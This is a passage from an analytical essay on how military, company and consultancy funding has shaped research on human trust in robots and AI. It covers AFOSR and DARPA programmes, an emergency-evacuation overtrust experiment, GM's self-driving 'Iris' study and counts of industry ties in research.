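No laboratory in this example changes its design or reports a false result. The factor of 1.5 is fairly modest compared with Holman and Bruner's simulations, where the larger grant increases an average researcher's number of trials from 75 to 175.

If the sponsor withdraws after the fourth round, both kinds of laboratory publish equally and the share stays at 84 per cent. A survey of current funders could therefore miss the effect of earlier money. If a second sponsor gives calibration laboratories the same advantage from the start, the advantages cancel out and the share remains at 50 per cent. If instead a public agency rewards the most prolific laboratories, raising the advantage from 1.5 to 1.8, the share after four rounds is 91 per cent.

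The speed of the change depends heavily on how often laboratories are replaced and how readily new ones copy what they read. In the last column, the same financial advantage moves the field by only 8 points. Real researchers also don't choose designs only by how often they see them, and those who notice that calibration is neglected may study it because there is less competition.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

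Selection does not require any researcher to change direction, but a sponsor could also try to pay researchers to change. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money this takes, using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research. Scientists can usually propose any topic to the NIH, but it sometimes sets money aside for topics it names. Myers scored how closely each of these targeted calls resembled each scientist's earlier papers, giving more weight to rare terms that both contained, then examined who applied. Among about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, the scientist applied in roughly one of every 1,800.

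Researchers strongly preferred funding calls close to their existing work. Moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of an earlier version of Myers's paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). That is a small move, equal to one step along Myers's list of possible next projects for a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. From nearest to furthest, the examples are a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, a vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus, and a new way of tracking genetic changes in viruses.

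The NIH offered far less than this. First-year awards from targeted calls were about 9 per cent larger than open awards in the same area and year, or about 22 per cent larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist. Premiums of that size will mostly attract researchers already working on related topics. This makes it more plausible that sponsors influence a field through selection, because finding sympathetic researchers is much cheaper than converting unsympathetic ones. It also makes it less likely that ordinary grants regularly persuade established scientists to give up their interests.

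Trust researchers may be easier to redirect than the biomedical scientists Myers studied. A single piece of equipment in a biomedical laboratory often costs more than $100,000, and a new topic may require a different one. A researcher who studies volunteers with a robot can use the same robot to switch from testing whether people catch its errors to testing whether they like it more. NIH staff also told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill gaps where the agency had no active grants. Scientists may already have found some of those topics unattractive, which would raise the NIH estimate.

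Career stage probably matters as well. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the study, emphasises the cost of redirecting scientists whose careers have already begun. A doctoral student has less to abandon and often takes a topic from whichever project can fund a student. Holman and Bruner's model also distinguishes between these groups. Its established researchers never change their methods, and only newcomers adopt those of productive colleagues.

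### Did military money redirect American physics?

Historians have debated for decades whether military funding redirected American physics in this way. The armed forces provided 96 per cent of the money for academic physics research in the United States in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954. Kaiser (2020) reproduces these figures from the historian Paul Forman in *Physics in the 20th Century*, a lecture course at MIT. Forman argued in 1987 that this money had redirected the discipline towards problems and techniques of military value, while physicists still believed they were choosing freely. The historian Daniel Kevles replied that physicists had kept their own aims and used military money to pursue them.

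There is evidence for both views. Physics Today's *Cold War science* reports that half of the Office of Naval Research's research and development money went to nonmilitary research, mostly at universities, which fits Kevles's account. It also describes a 2015 article by Benjamin Wilson that supports Forman by tracing nonlinear optics, the study of how intense light behaves in materials, to hopes in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers. Scientists could also influence their sponsors. Kevles notes in *Cold war and hot physics* that civilian scientists became deeply involved in advising the government, so the military may have wanted some things because physicists had recommended them.

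Part of the disagreement is about what would have happened without military funding. Forman wrote of its "distorting" effects, which implies that physics would otherwise have taken a different course. Nearly all the money came from one kind of source, so historians have no large group of American physicists with civilian funding to compare. Trust research allows better comparisons because several kinds of funder have supported it. Redirection is also not necessarily harmful. Understanding Society's *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017) points out that most people approve of the work universities did on military technology in the Second World War. An army that paid researchers to reduce overtrust would be redirecting them towards calibration.

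If Forman's account applies to trust research, the field's questions should follow its sponsors' needs, even in papers presented as basic science. New topics should appear after the calls that ask for them, and a laboratory that moves from a civilian grant to a military one should start asking different questions. How those questions change would depend on what the sponsor needs, which for defence money depends on the programme. On Kevles's account, a laboratory's questions should stay much the same when its funder changes, although its experiments might use a military robot instead. Calls for proposals would tend to draw on ideas that researchers had already published, and groups with different funders would divide their effort between raising trust and calibrating it in similar proportions.

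Under industrial selection, each laboratory keeps its own aims, as Kevles would expect, while the field as a whole moves towards what sponsors want, as Forman would expect. A study that followed individual laboratories through a change of funder could therefore find no effect even if funding had transformed the field. To detect selection, researchers would also have to record which laboratories won grants, how much those laboratories grew, and whose methods their former students and other newcomers later used.

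## Defence funding: what military programmes asked trust researchers to find out

The research programmes of the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk technology, reflect concern about both too little trust in machines and too much. Some defence officials have talked about getting soldiers to trust machines, but armed forces have also lost people because operators trusted a machine too much.

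### Why armed forces fear both disuse and overtrust

A robot is a waste of money if soldiers refuse to use it. The US military sent an armed ground robot called SWORD to Iraq in 2007, but soldiers never used it in the field. Hancock, Billings and colleagues report in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2011) that malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and that soldiers did not trust it to behave safely. Their reluctance looks sensible. An army in that position needs a better robot, but it could easily blame its soldiers' attitudes and pay for research on those instead.

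The Air Force had better reason to want more trust in a system that takes over the controls when an F-16 is about to hit the ground. Its researchers tracked pilots' opinions of the system for three years, as Lyons (2021) describes in *Trust Research in AFRL*, an overview of work at the Air Force Research Laboratory. In the first year, they surveyed 142 pilots and interviewed 168. Trust was moderate at best, early errors had caused uncertainty, and some units flew with the system switched off. By the third year, when they surveyed 77 pilots and interviewed 103, trust was very high throughout.

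In between, pilots had learned more about the system and gained more direct experience of it, and many had seen a video of it saving a student. The researchers had also passed their results to engineers, who improved the system and were preparing a fix for unwanted activations. Trust therefore rose as the system improved and pilots gathered evidence about it, as it should when trust is calibrated. However, Lyons reports no check for overtrust, such as whether pilots had begun to take more risks near the ground.

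The standard military example of overtrust is the Patriot missile-defence system. In 2003 Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three aircrew. According to Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, the operators had enough time to see that the targets were not missiles and stop the engagements, but didn't because their training had taught them to trust the system. Their trust was reinforced by its record of intercepting all nine of the ballistic missiles it engaged in that war. But the Army had tested it before the war with only tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights, while friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties during it. Trusting the Patriot less would not have solved the problem, because it could also fail to engage real missiles. In 1991 it did not engage an incoming missile, and 28 American soldiers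 died in their barracks.

How much trust a military should want depends on what each kind of mistake costs. In the invented example of 100 decisions, suppose that accepting a wrong answer does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The total harm is the number of right answers rejected plus k times the number of wrong answers accepted:

- 20 + 10k at first
- 4 + 19k with the persuasive design
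- 8 + 6k with the calibrating design

Persuasion is better than doing nothing only if k is below 16/9 (about 1.8), and better than calibration only if k is below about 0.3. For the F-16 system, k is probably tiny, because a needless pull-up usually does little harm and a missed one kills the pilot. A sponsor could reasonably want pilots to leave that system on nearly all the time. For a missile battery that might fire on friendly aircraft, k is much larger, and the same sponsor should want operators who question what they see.

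Razin works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, and Alexander works at the Pentagon's office for operational testing. They write that military "systems should not necessarily be designed to maximize trust", but that vendors and contractors have an interest in maximising it. They also quote Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, who said in 2021 that "operators must come to trust the outputs of AI systems". Trust is also the stated end goal of the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy. Researchers could find support in official statements whether or not they aimed to maximise trust, so it matters which aim the research offices wrote into their calls for proposals.

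### What the Air Force asked for

The Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR) pays for basic research at universities, companies and the Air Force's own laboratory. Its Trust and Influence programme funds research on trust, both between people and between people and machines, and on influence, meaning how messages, air strikes and other actions affect the attitudes of foreign populations. On its *Trust and Influence* page for the 2012 call, AFOSR asked for an empirical science of trust and did not mention calibration.

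Joseph Lyons, who then ran the programme, gave a fuller account at a review in March 2013. In his slides, *Trust and Influence* (Lyons, 2013), he defined the subject as how people "establish, maintain, and repair trust" in each other and in technology. He also quoted a 2010 Air Force report on future technology, which called "certifiable trust in autonomous systems" the "single greatest technological barrier" to gaining the advantages of autonomy.

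The phrase "certifiable trust" may suggest a sponsor who sees distrust as an obstacle to adoption, but it could equally mean proof that a system deserves trust, since engineers certify machines by testing them. Lyons leaned towards calibration in his summary of the problem. He wrote that greater use of supervisory control and teaming "increases need for appropriate trust", warned that reliable automation can lead to catastrophic error, and added, "Appropriate reliance is really hard!" One of the Air Force laboratory's projects at the time studied how fatigue affects trust calibration.

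Calibration then entered the programme's public description. A U.S. Air Force page for the 2016 call, issued when Benjamin Knott ran the programme, lists both "trust-building" and "trust calibration" among the concepts it would invest in. An undated version of AFOSR's *Trust and Influence* page states the ideal most clearly, describing research on how to design high-performing teams of people and machines "through properly calibrated trust". This version is probably somewhat later, since it names Knott's successor, Laura Steckman.

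The Air Force also made calibration a requirement in a small competition. Innovare Advancement Center's *Trusted AI Challenge Series* (2021) invited two-page proposals on four topics for the Air Force laboratory and its partners. AFOSR co-sponsored a topic about analysts who use AI to examine data and write reports, with up to $100,000 each for one to three projects. The sponsors said that trust between analyst and AI must be "appropriately calibrated" and wanted solutions to include ways to measure or achieve this. They would judge success by whether people and AI did the work better and more efficiently together. This standard is harder to meet than a higher trust rating, provided that the AI sometimes makes mistakes in the test.

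The Trust and Influence entry in AFOSR's 2026 call, *Research Interests of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research*, again invites research on how people establish, maintain and repair trust in machines. Specific interests include what drives trust, how to measure it as it changes, and how social cues such as appearance, voice and personality affect it. AFOSR also welcomes work on ethics and responsible AI, but the entry does not mention calibration or overtrust.

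The omission of calibration from the 2026 entry may reflect editing more than policy. The research interests in drivers, social cues, measurement and teamwork are nearly the same as in 2016, when the description did include calibration. Steckman is named on both the 2026 entry and the page that promotes calibrated trust. The entry also does not rule out proposals to study overtrust.

The wording could still affect which proposals AFOSR receives. "Establish, maintain and repair" leaves out helping people withdraw trust from a machine that is no longer trustworthy. A proposal to find the voice that makes people trust a robot most would fit the entry as written, even with no plan to check whether they should trust it. If such proposals were common and AFOSR funded them, that would be enough to change the field through industrial selection. AFOSR typically awards $100,000 to $300,000 a year for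 three years, which could support a student and a series of experiments.

Other parts of the same call place more emphasis on human oversight. In its Symbiotic Systems programme, AFOSR asks researchers to find the thresholds at which a machine's speed or complexity "overwhelms human judgment", and to find out when a difference in speed between people and AI makes people lose track of the situation and lose control. Under Computational Cognition and Machine Intelligence, it wants machines that fully communicate how uncertain their recommendations are, which would give users some of the information they need to calibrate their trust. These entries mostly do not use the word "trust", and a reader who judged the Air Force only by its Trust and Influence entry would miss them.

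The Air Force drew its questions partly from researchers. Lyons's 2013 slides cite Lee and See on how trust leads to reliance, and Parasuraman and Riley on the unintended effects of automation. In the 2021 overview, Lyons describes a 2012 workshop on trust in autonomous systems with 40 experts from universities, industry and government, which fed into a research initiative and several grants. Lyons was a trust researcher as well as a funder. This fits Kevles's view of physics, in which scientists helped the military decide what it wanted. It also makes a topic's rise after a funding call weaker evidence that funding steered the field, because the topic may have come from researchers before it appeared in the call.

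### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA made appropriate trust part of the central aim of a much larger programme. In its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the agency sought machine-learning systems that could explain their decisions, so that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" them. The agency had in mind intelligence analysts and operators who test autonomous vehicles. The analysts receive recommendations from software that often raises false alarms, and must decide which to pursue. The operators must work out when to use the vehicles on future missions, including missions the designers had not planned for. Both groups sometimes need to reject the machine's output, so an explanation that only made them more comfortable would be of little use.

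The evaluation plan reflected this aim. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 progress report, list several things to measure:

- whether users found the explanations clear and useful
- whether they understood the system well enough to predict what it would do
- whether they performed their task better
- whether their future use and trust were appropriate
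- whether they could identify and correct errors, which counted as "extra credit"

Experiments would compare people who received full, partial or no explanations, and would include a conventional AI system as a baseline. Eleven teams built the systems, and another team studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory supplied the evaluation framework, but in the first phase the teams chose their own test problems and ran their own experiments.

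The word "appropriate" was easily lost in summaries. Gunning and Aha's abstract says that the teams were assessing how well explanations "improve user understanding, user trust, and user task performance". The abstract of a later retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), gives the original goal as helping users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI. Abstracts are short, so the omission proves little.

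The reported results are better evidence. Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides, that 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, about 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example through an online marketplace for small tasks. Turek highlights the finding that people trusted a self-driving car significantly more when they could give it advice than when it only explained itself. The slides present this as a success without addressing whether the extra trust was warranted. Some of it may have been, since the advice also made the car safer. Turek also highlights the finding that users preferred systems that gave explanations, but this doesn't show whether they relied on those systems wisely.

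Other findings are closer to what DARPA had asked for. Explanations helped people more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. They improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. In one study, radiologists looked at examples chosen to show how an algorithm diagnosed a collapsed lung. They became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at identifying the condition itself. That is useful for calibration, because a person who can predict a system's answers is better able to anticipate its mistakes.

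DARPA asked for appropriate trust and planned to measure it, then in places reported higher trust as an achievement in itself. It paid for measures of whether people could correct errors, which suggests it wanted more than acceptance. But DARPA's own managers wrote the summaries that presented higher trust as an achievement, so the shift can't be blamed entirely on university researchers.

### How often military research budgets mention trust

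The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, looked at how much of the Pentagon's research on autonomy and AI dealt with trust. It found the word in the budget descriptions of only 18 of 789 research components related to autonomy (2.3 per cent) and 11 of 287 related to AI (3.8 per cent). Some components belong to both groups. The figures cover programmes in 2020, according to *Will Commanders Trust Their New AI Weapons and Tools?*, a Defense One article in which CSET researchers explain their findings.

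These numbers don't suggest that the military was spending heavily across its research programmes to make soldiers trust machines, but they are a crude measure. A component might study reliance, explanation or operator error without using the word "trust", while another might use it only in a phrase such as "trusted partners". The count also gives each component equal weight, whatever its budget. A sum that is trivial for the Pentagon could dominate a small academic field, so the military share of published research on human-robot interaction (HRI) is a better measure of its influence.

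CSET saw the low count as a gap and recommended more research on "the drivers of trust" in teams of people and machines, much the same subject AFOSR had listed. According to the Defense One article, the main worry was disuse. Operators who distrusted a system would be reluctant to follow its recommendations, and the military would lose the speed and precision it had paid for. CSET's researchers also wanted AI to become more reliable and transparent, and warned that neglecting this could lead to misuse and unintended escalation. But their argument for studying trust is mostly about people who trust too little.

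### What the funded studies examined

Richard Pak, a psychologist at Clemson University, had an AFOSR grant to study how human-like features affect trust in an automated aid. He and his colleagues had already found that a human-like aid increased younger adults' trust and improved the performance of both younger and older adults. Under the grant, Pak varied the apparent age and gender of an agent that helped people with a difficult medical problem. The agent was right 45, 70 or 95 per cent of the time.

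Lyons's 2013 slides give early results from younger participants. The agent's appearance made no difference when it was 95 per cent reliable. At 70 per cent the older male agent stood out, and at 45 per cent the older female one did. Lyons suggested that people might associate older men with medical expertise and older women with care. The pattern was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the study needs repeating before anyone relies on this result.

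An agent's apparent age and gender have nothing to do with its accuracy, so any trust they add is unwarranted. In Pak's results they seemed to matter only when the agent was often wrong, which is when extra trust does most harm. With the same funding and research question, the finding could help a designer choose a face to sell a mediocre system, or help one who wanted calibrated trust decide what to avoid. Because Pak varied reliability as well as appearance, the experiment could at least show whether trust followed accuracy.

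Hancock and colleagues' meta-analysis was the field's first statistical summary of what affects trust in robots. They found 29 studies from 1996 to 2010 and could use 10 to analyse correlations and 11 to analyse experiments. The average correlation between trust and the factors studied was 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the experiments, the average effect was 0.71 standard deviations, which is fairly large.

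| Factor | Average correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| The robot overall | 0.24 |
| The robot's performance, such as its reliability | 0.34 |
| Characteristics of the person | 0.09 |
| The environment, including the task and team | 0.11 |

Trust was most strongly linked to the robot's performance, which is reassuring for calibration. It was less strongly linked to the robot's attributes, such as personality and human likeness. The estimates for the person and the environment were too uncertain to rule out no relationship with trust, and all the figures come from only a few studies.

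The meta-analysis could not show whether people trusted robots by the right amount. It included only studies that measured trust as an outcome and excluded those that manipulated trust to study its effects. A positive effect meant more trust, whether or not that trust was warranted. This approach suited the question of what influences trust, but it left out much of the evidence on what happens when people trust too much. In the introduction, Hancock and colleagues describe encouraging trust in robots as "perhaps foremost" among the field's challenges, but they also warn of both misuse and disuse. They say that existing experiments mostly tried to find the best level of trust for a given outcome, such as team performance.

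The study had close links to the Army. One of its authors worked at the Army Research Laboratory, which published a version as its own numbered report, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust*. The University of Central Florida also lists the article on its *Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance* page, which describes the university's work for an Army-backed research consortium. These links show that the Army was interested, but they are weaker evidence than a funding statement and don't show that the Army chose the method.

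The best-known military-funded study of overtrust began by asking whether people would trust a robot enough to follow it out of a burning building. Robinette, Li and colleagues reported it in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how they recruited 42 volunteers, mostly students, without telling them what the experiment was about. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" first led each person to a conference room. For some, it went into the wrong room and circled twice on the way. For several others, it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they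 had come in through.

Robinette said that all of the volunteers followed the robot, however badly it had performed before, although the researchers had expected people to ignore one that had already failed. People began to question it only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, participants had not trusted a robot that made mistakes. The researchers suspected that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure.

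It is less clear how much of this was overtrust. A robot that takes a wrong turn on the way to a meeting might still be able to lead people to a fire exit, and volunteers in a university building may have assumed that nobody would put them in real danger. But those who had just heard that the robot was broken had good reason to prefer the door they knew, and following a robot towards a blocked room is even harder to defend.

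AFOSR paid for part of the research under a contract that, judging by its number, was awarded in 2013. A university chair in bioengineering provided the rest of the acknowledged support. The researchers' interest in raising trust seems to predate that contract. In an earlier paper, *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, Robinette and Howard asked how a robot should behave "to best increase your trust" and tested 15 volunteers in a simulated building. The surprising result of the 2016 experiment changed the question, although the source of funding stayed the same. Alan Wagner, another member of the team, said afterwards that they had wanted to know whether people would trust rescue robots, and that a more important question might now be "how to prevent them from trusting these robots too much".

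The Air Force continued to support Wagner's work on evacuation after his group found that people overtrusted robots, unlike the drug companies that dropped Winkle. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2020) acknowledges a new AFOSR grant and money from the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency. Nayyar and Wagner hoped to deploy real evacuation robots in the near term, and one of their concerns was that people might follow a crowd instead of the robot. Even after the overtrust finding, the group's questions still included how to get people to follow the robot.

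## Company funding: carmakers, technology firms and consultancies

The Air Force states in public calls what it wants to learn about trust, but a company can support a researcher without publishing anything. Besides providing money, it can employ researchers, write papers with academics, and decide who may use its data, AI models and computers. Funding statements record little of this, so a reader who relied on them alone would underestimate how involved companies are in research on their own products.

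### How companies reach researchers

Company scientists usually need permission to publish. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, argue that this lets a company publish findings that favour its products and withhold others without falsifying any results. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, cite leaked documents in which Google told its researchers to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations teams about papers on certain topics. Academics who co-write papers with company researchers may face the same review.

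Control over access gives a company influence even over researchers it doesn't pay. For a set of studies on social media and the 2020 US election, Meta worked with academics who could choose their own team, but only from people who had already taken part in an earlier Meta project. Meta also had to approve every experimental design. The project's outside observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that Meta introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content while the studies were running, and that the journals' reviewers didn't know about them. A trust study could go wrong in the same way if a company supplied an assistant while temporarily filtering out its errors more carefully than usual. Participants' trust would then look more justified than that of ordinary customers.

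Computing power matters too. According to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones in 2021. Canada's public computing platform had recently met only a fifth of academic demand for the processors used to train AI.

Trust researchers probably depend on companies less than this suggests. The Georgia Tech team needed one robot and some artificial smoke, and an experimenter can use a small model or prewritten answers to test whether people follow bad advice. But studying how people's reliance on a commercial assistant changes over a year requires the company's records, and long studies of this kind would be best at detecting overtrust.

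### How common company ties are

The most thorough recent count of industry ties covers social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They checked whether each author had recently been funded by, worked for, or written a paper with an employee of Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. "Recently" meant within the three to five years for which the journal asks authors to declare competing interests. The researchers confirmed every funding and employment tie by hand.

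About half of the articles had at least one author with such a tie, but only a fifth gave readers any sign of one. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had a tie that the researchers found. The definition of a tie is broad. Past collaboration was the most common kind, and a paper with ten authors counts if one of them once wrote a paper with somebody at Google. These figures measure contact between companies and the field, and are weak evidence of how much control companies have.

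Studies of AI research have used narrower definitions. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and counted only those that acknowledged company funding. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, instead checked where authors worked in 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. About nine in ten of the papers with a company author were collaborations with outside researchers.

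Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley to count how many had received awards or grants from any of 14 large technology companies.

| Study | What counted as a tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026 | An author with recent company funding, employment or collaboration | 49% of social media articles |
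| Gnewuch and Ruas | Company funding acknowledged in the paper | 4% of AI papers in 2016, 11% in 2020, 9% in 2022 |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | An author employed by a company | 28% of language papers from 2000 to 2024, over a third in 2024 |
| Brookings | An author employed by a company | 22% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2000, 38% in 2020 |
| Abdalla and Abdalla | A grant or award from a large technology company at any time | 52% of professors whose funding was known |

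The results range from 4 to 52 per cent, and much of the variation comes from differences in definitions. The professors' figure is also uncertain because Abdalla and Abdalla could not establish the funding of 118 of the 267. The true share could be anywhere from 29 per cent, if none of those 118 had received company money, to 73 per cent, if all of them had.

Abdalla and Abdalla were particularly concerned about professors who had published on the ethics of AI. They found that 58 per cent of those with known funding (19 of 33) had received company money, the same share as among all professors working on AI (48 of 83). The equal shares suggest that companies funded these professors out of a general interest in AI more than to win over critics. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs, internships and support during graduate study, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers had some tie, which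 left only one without ties for comparison.

Counts based on acknowledgements are probably far too low. Bak-Coleman's group tested this by reading the CVs of academics who had edited some of the 295 articles. Only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded one of these editors appeared in published funding statements or public lists of awards. The sample was small, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 25 per cent. Even at 25 per cent, treating every paper without a funding statement as independent would misclassify a great deal of company-supported work. This mistake is easy to make in natural language processing, because the field's main association doesn't require authors to declare conflicts of interest at its conferences.

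### What company-tied papers study, and who reads them

Company ties in social media research varied by topic. The 2026 study sorted the articles into five topics according to the sources they shared. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, which included many experiments on whether people would pass on false headlines. Research on how the platforms work had unusually few. This resembles gambling companies' preference for studies of gamblers over studies of the games. In the other three topics, which included mental health, ties were about as common as expected by chance.

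Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not claim to know why. Companies may have changed what researchers wanted to study, or picked researchers who already studied users. Independent researchers may also have had to work on questions they could answer without a company's help.

The ties were concentrated among a few people. Only 21 per cent of the 1,210 authors had any, but those with six or more of these high-profile papers almost always did. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79 per cent of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, with companies backing a small group whose work then dominates the journals, but so would companies approaching people who were already prominent. People who publish more also have more co-authors, and so more chances of having written with a company employee.

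Other researchers cite company-funded work more often. In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, the median paper with company funding had 86 citations, about twice the median of 44 for papers with public or charitable funding. The median for papers with no declared funding was 10. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12 per cent of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4 per cent of papers with other funding, but the two groups had different thresholds. Each threshold was the group's h-index, which is the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each. A company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while a paper in the larger group with other funding needed 893, so the medians are the fairer comparison.

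Company-funded work may attract citations because it is better or more useful. Gnewuch and Ruas mention PyTorch, a programming tool from Meta that AI researchers use and cite constantly. But the reason for the citations matters less to a field's direction than their effect. In the invented example of industrial selection, trust-raising laboratories became more common because they published more papers for newcomers to copy. If newcomers are more likely to copy a paper that others cite, a sponsor could produce the same shift without funding any extra papers.

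These counts show that company ties are common in fields close to trust research and that researchers often don't declare them, but none of the counts covers trust research itself. Finding out how company money affected a question about trust requires looking at particular studies.

### A car called Iris

In the early 2010s, General Motors (GM) paid for a study of whether people would trust a self-driving car more if it seemed human. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator and divided them at random into three groups. One group drove an ordinary car. Another had a car that could control its own steering and speed, while the experimenter read from a script explaining its features and what was about to happen. The third group had the same self-driving car, but it was named Iris and a recorded female voice read a slightly adapted version of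 the script.

Everyone drove two courses of about six minutes. After the first, participants rated how intelligent the car seemed and how much they liked and trusted it. On the second, another vehicle pulled out and hit them. The researchers designed this crash to be practically unavoidable, and only one person avoided it. They measured how much each participant's heart rate rose and had 42 students rate how startled each person looked on video. They counted a calmer reaction as a sign of trust.

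On a measure that combined questionnaire ratings with reactions to the crash, people trusted Iris moderately more than the plain self-driving car, by 0.48 standard deviations. The difference came mainly from reactions to the crash, where it was 0.68. On the questionnaire alone, trust in the two self-driving cars did not differ significantly (p = 0.14), and people liked them about equally. The main claim, that a human-like car raises trust, therefore depends on whether staying calm in a crash counts as trust.

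It may be, but there are other explanations. A familiar recorded voice could soothe even someone who doubts the car's driving. One group had also been listening to the car and the other to an experimenter, which could affect how relaxed they were. And heart rate and startle were only weakly correlated (0.28), so they may not have been measuring the same thing.

The study fits the definition of a trust-raising study quite closely. The two self-driving cars drove equally well, so the name and voice gave people no reason to think Iris was more competent. If people had trusted the plain car too little, the extra trust might have been a useful correction, but the researchers did not check how much trust the car deserved. They also gave the car no failure that an alert driver could have caught, so overtrust could hardly show up in the results. The closest they came to testing for it was measuring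 how long people looked away from the simulator, which was less than 3 per cent of the time in both self-driving cars. This is mildly reassuring, but twelve minutes in a laboratory is too short for most people to become bored and distracted by their phones.

In an interview with Nesterak, *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, Epley said that the study was done through a GM grant. He said that carmakers wanted to know whether people would be willing to trust such vehicles, and described the main challenge for engineers as "can you get people to use it?" The paper ends with a similar point, that even the best technology is of little benefit if consumers won't use it. Waytz's CV (2024) lists a GM grant of $224,143 for 2011 and 2012, entitled "Effective interaction with Autonomous Agents".

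In 2010, before the grant, Waytz, Epley and another colleague had published work showing that people who tend to see human qualities in objects are also more willing to trust technology. The grant therefore doesn't mean that GM changed what the researchers thought. GM appears to have found researchers whose theory suited its problem, as industrial selection would predict, and paid for a test in a car. The researchers also had wider interests. They presented the experiment as a test of how people attribute minds to machines, and in the same interview Epley worried that somebody might design a phone that was "the social equivalent of heroin".

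At about the same time, the Air Force funded Richard Pak's study of human-like medical aids, which tested a very similar idea. But Pak also varied how reliable the aid was, and GM's study had no equivalent. One pair of studies can't show that military funders ask better questions than carmakers, and each team might have designed the same experiment with a different funder.

### When trust becomes something to promote

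Consultancies sell advice on adopting AI, so unlike carmakers, they gain when other organisations use it, whichever company made the system. KPMG, one of the largest, funded the University of Melbourne's 2025 global survey of trust in AI. Surveys like this can show what worries people and how attitudes differ between countries. They are much less useful for judging calibration, because "AI" covers everything from spam filters to medical software, and these have no single level of accuracy to compare the answers with. If people in one country say they don't trust AI, they may be undertrusting it, or they may have used bad systems and drawn the right conclusion. A firm that sells advice on adoption has a reason to prefer the first reading. However, the survey also asked employees whether they relied on AI output without checking it, which is much closer to a question about overtrust.

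Companies can also influence which studies people in the field read. In 2016, Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded the Partnership on AI to develop good practice in the use of AI. It later asked 30 people from companies and universities to compile a reading list on trust in AI. In *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022) labelled the 78 texts the group chose, working mainly from the abstracts and allowing several labels per text. Of these texts, 64 per cent dealt with what affects trust or distrust, a category they called "promoting", while only 16 per cent dealt with what trust and distrust lead to.

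The second figure is more worrying, because people who write about what increases trust without considering its effects are unlikely to notice when there is too much of it. But the first category is broader than its name suggests, since it would also include a study of how to make people more sceptical of a bad system. The list also reflects what 30 people thought worth reading, and they had added more theory after noticing that it leaned towards work on explaining AI decisions.

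One of the three authors, Richards, worked at IBM, but their review does little to argue for more trust. They complain that researchers treat trust as a simple thing that everyone understands. They also point out that any explanation of a system has to omit some details, which may be the ones a user needs to calibrate trust. Yet when they classify the aims a paper might have regarding trust, their examples are to gain, maintain or restore it. Like the Air Force's list, theirs leaves out helping people withdraw trust. Since one list came from a military funder and the other from two academics and an IBM researcher, the omission may be a habit of the field that sponsors share and did not need to impose.

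The company link is even looser for Benk and colleagues, two of whom worked in an ETH Zurich laboratory named after the Swiss insurer Mobiliar. Their review of trust research lists adoption, acceptance and appropriate use together as good outcomes that trust can bring. A company that wants more customers and a researcher who wants calibrated trust could both agree with that list.

### Company researchers who studied overreliance

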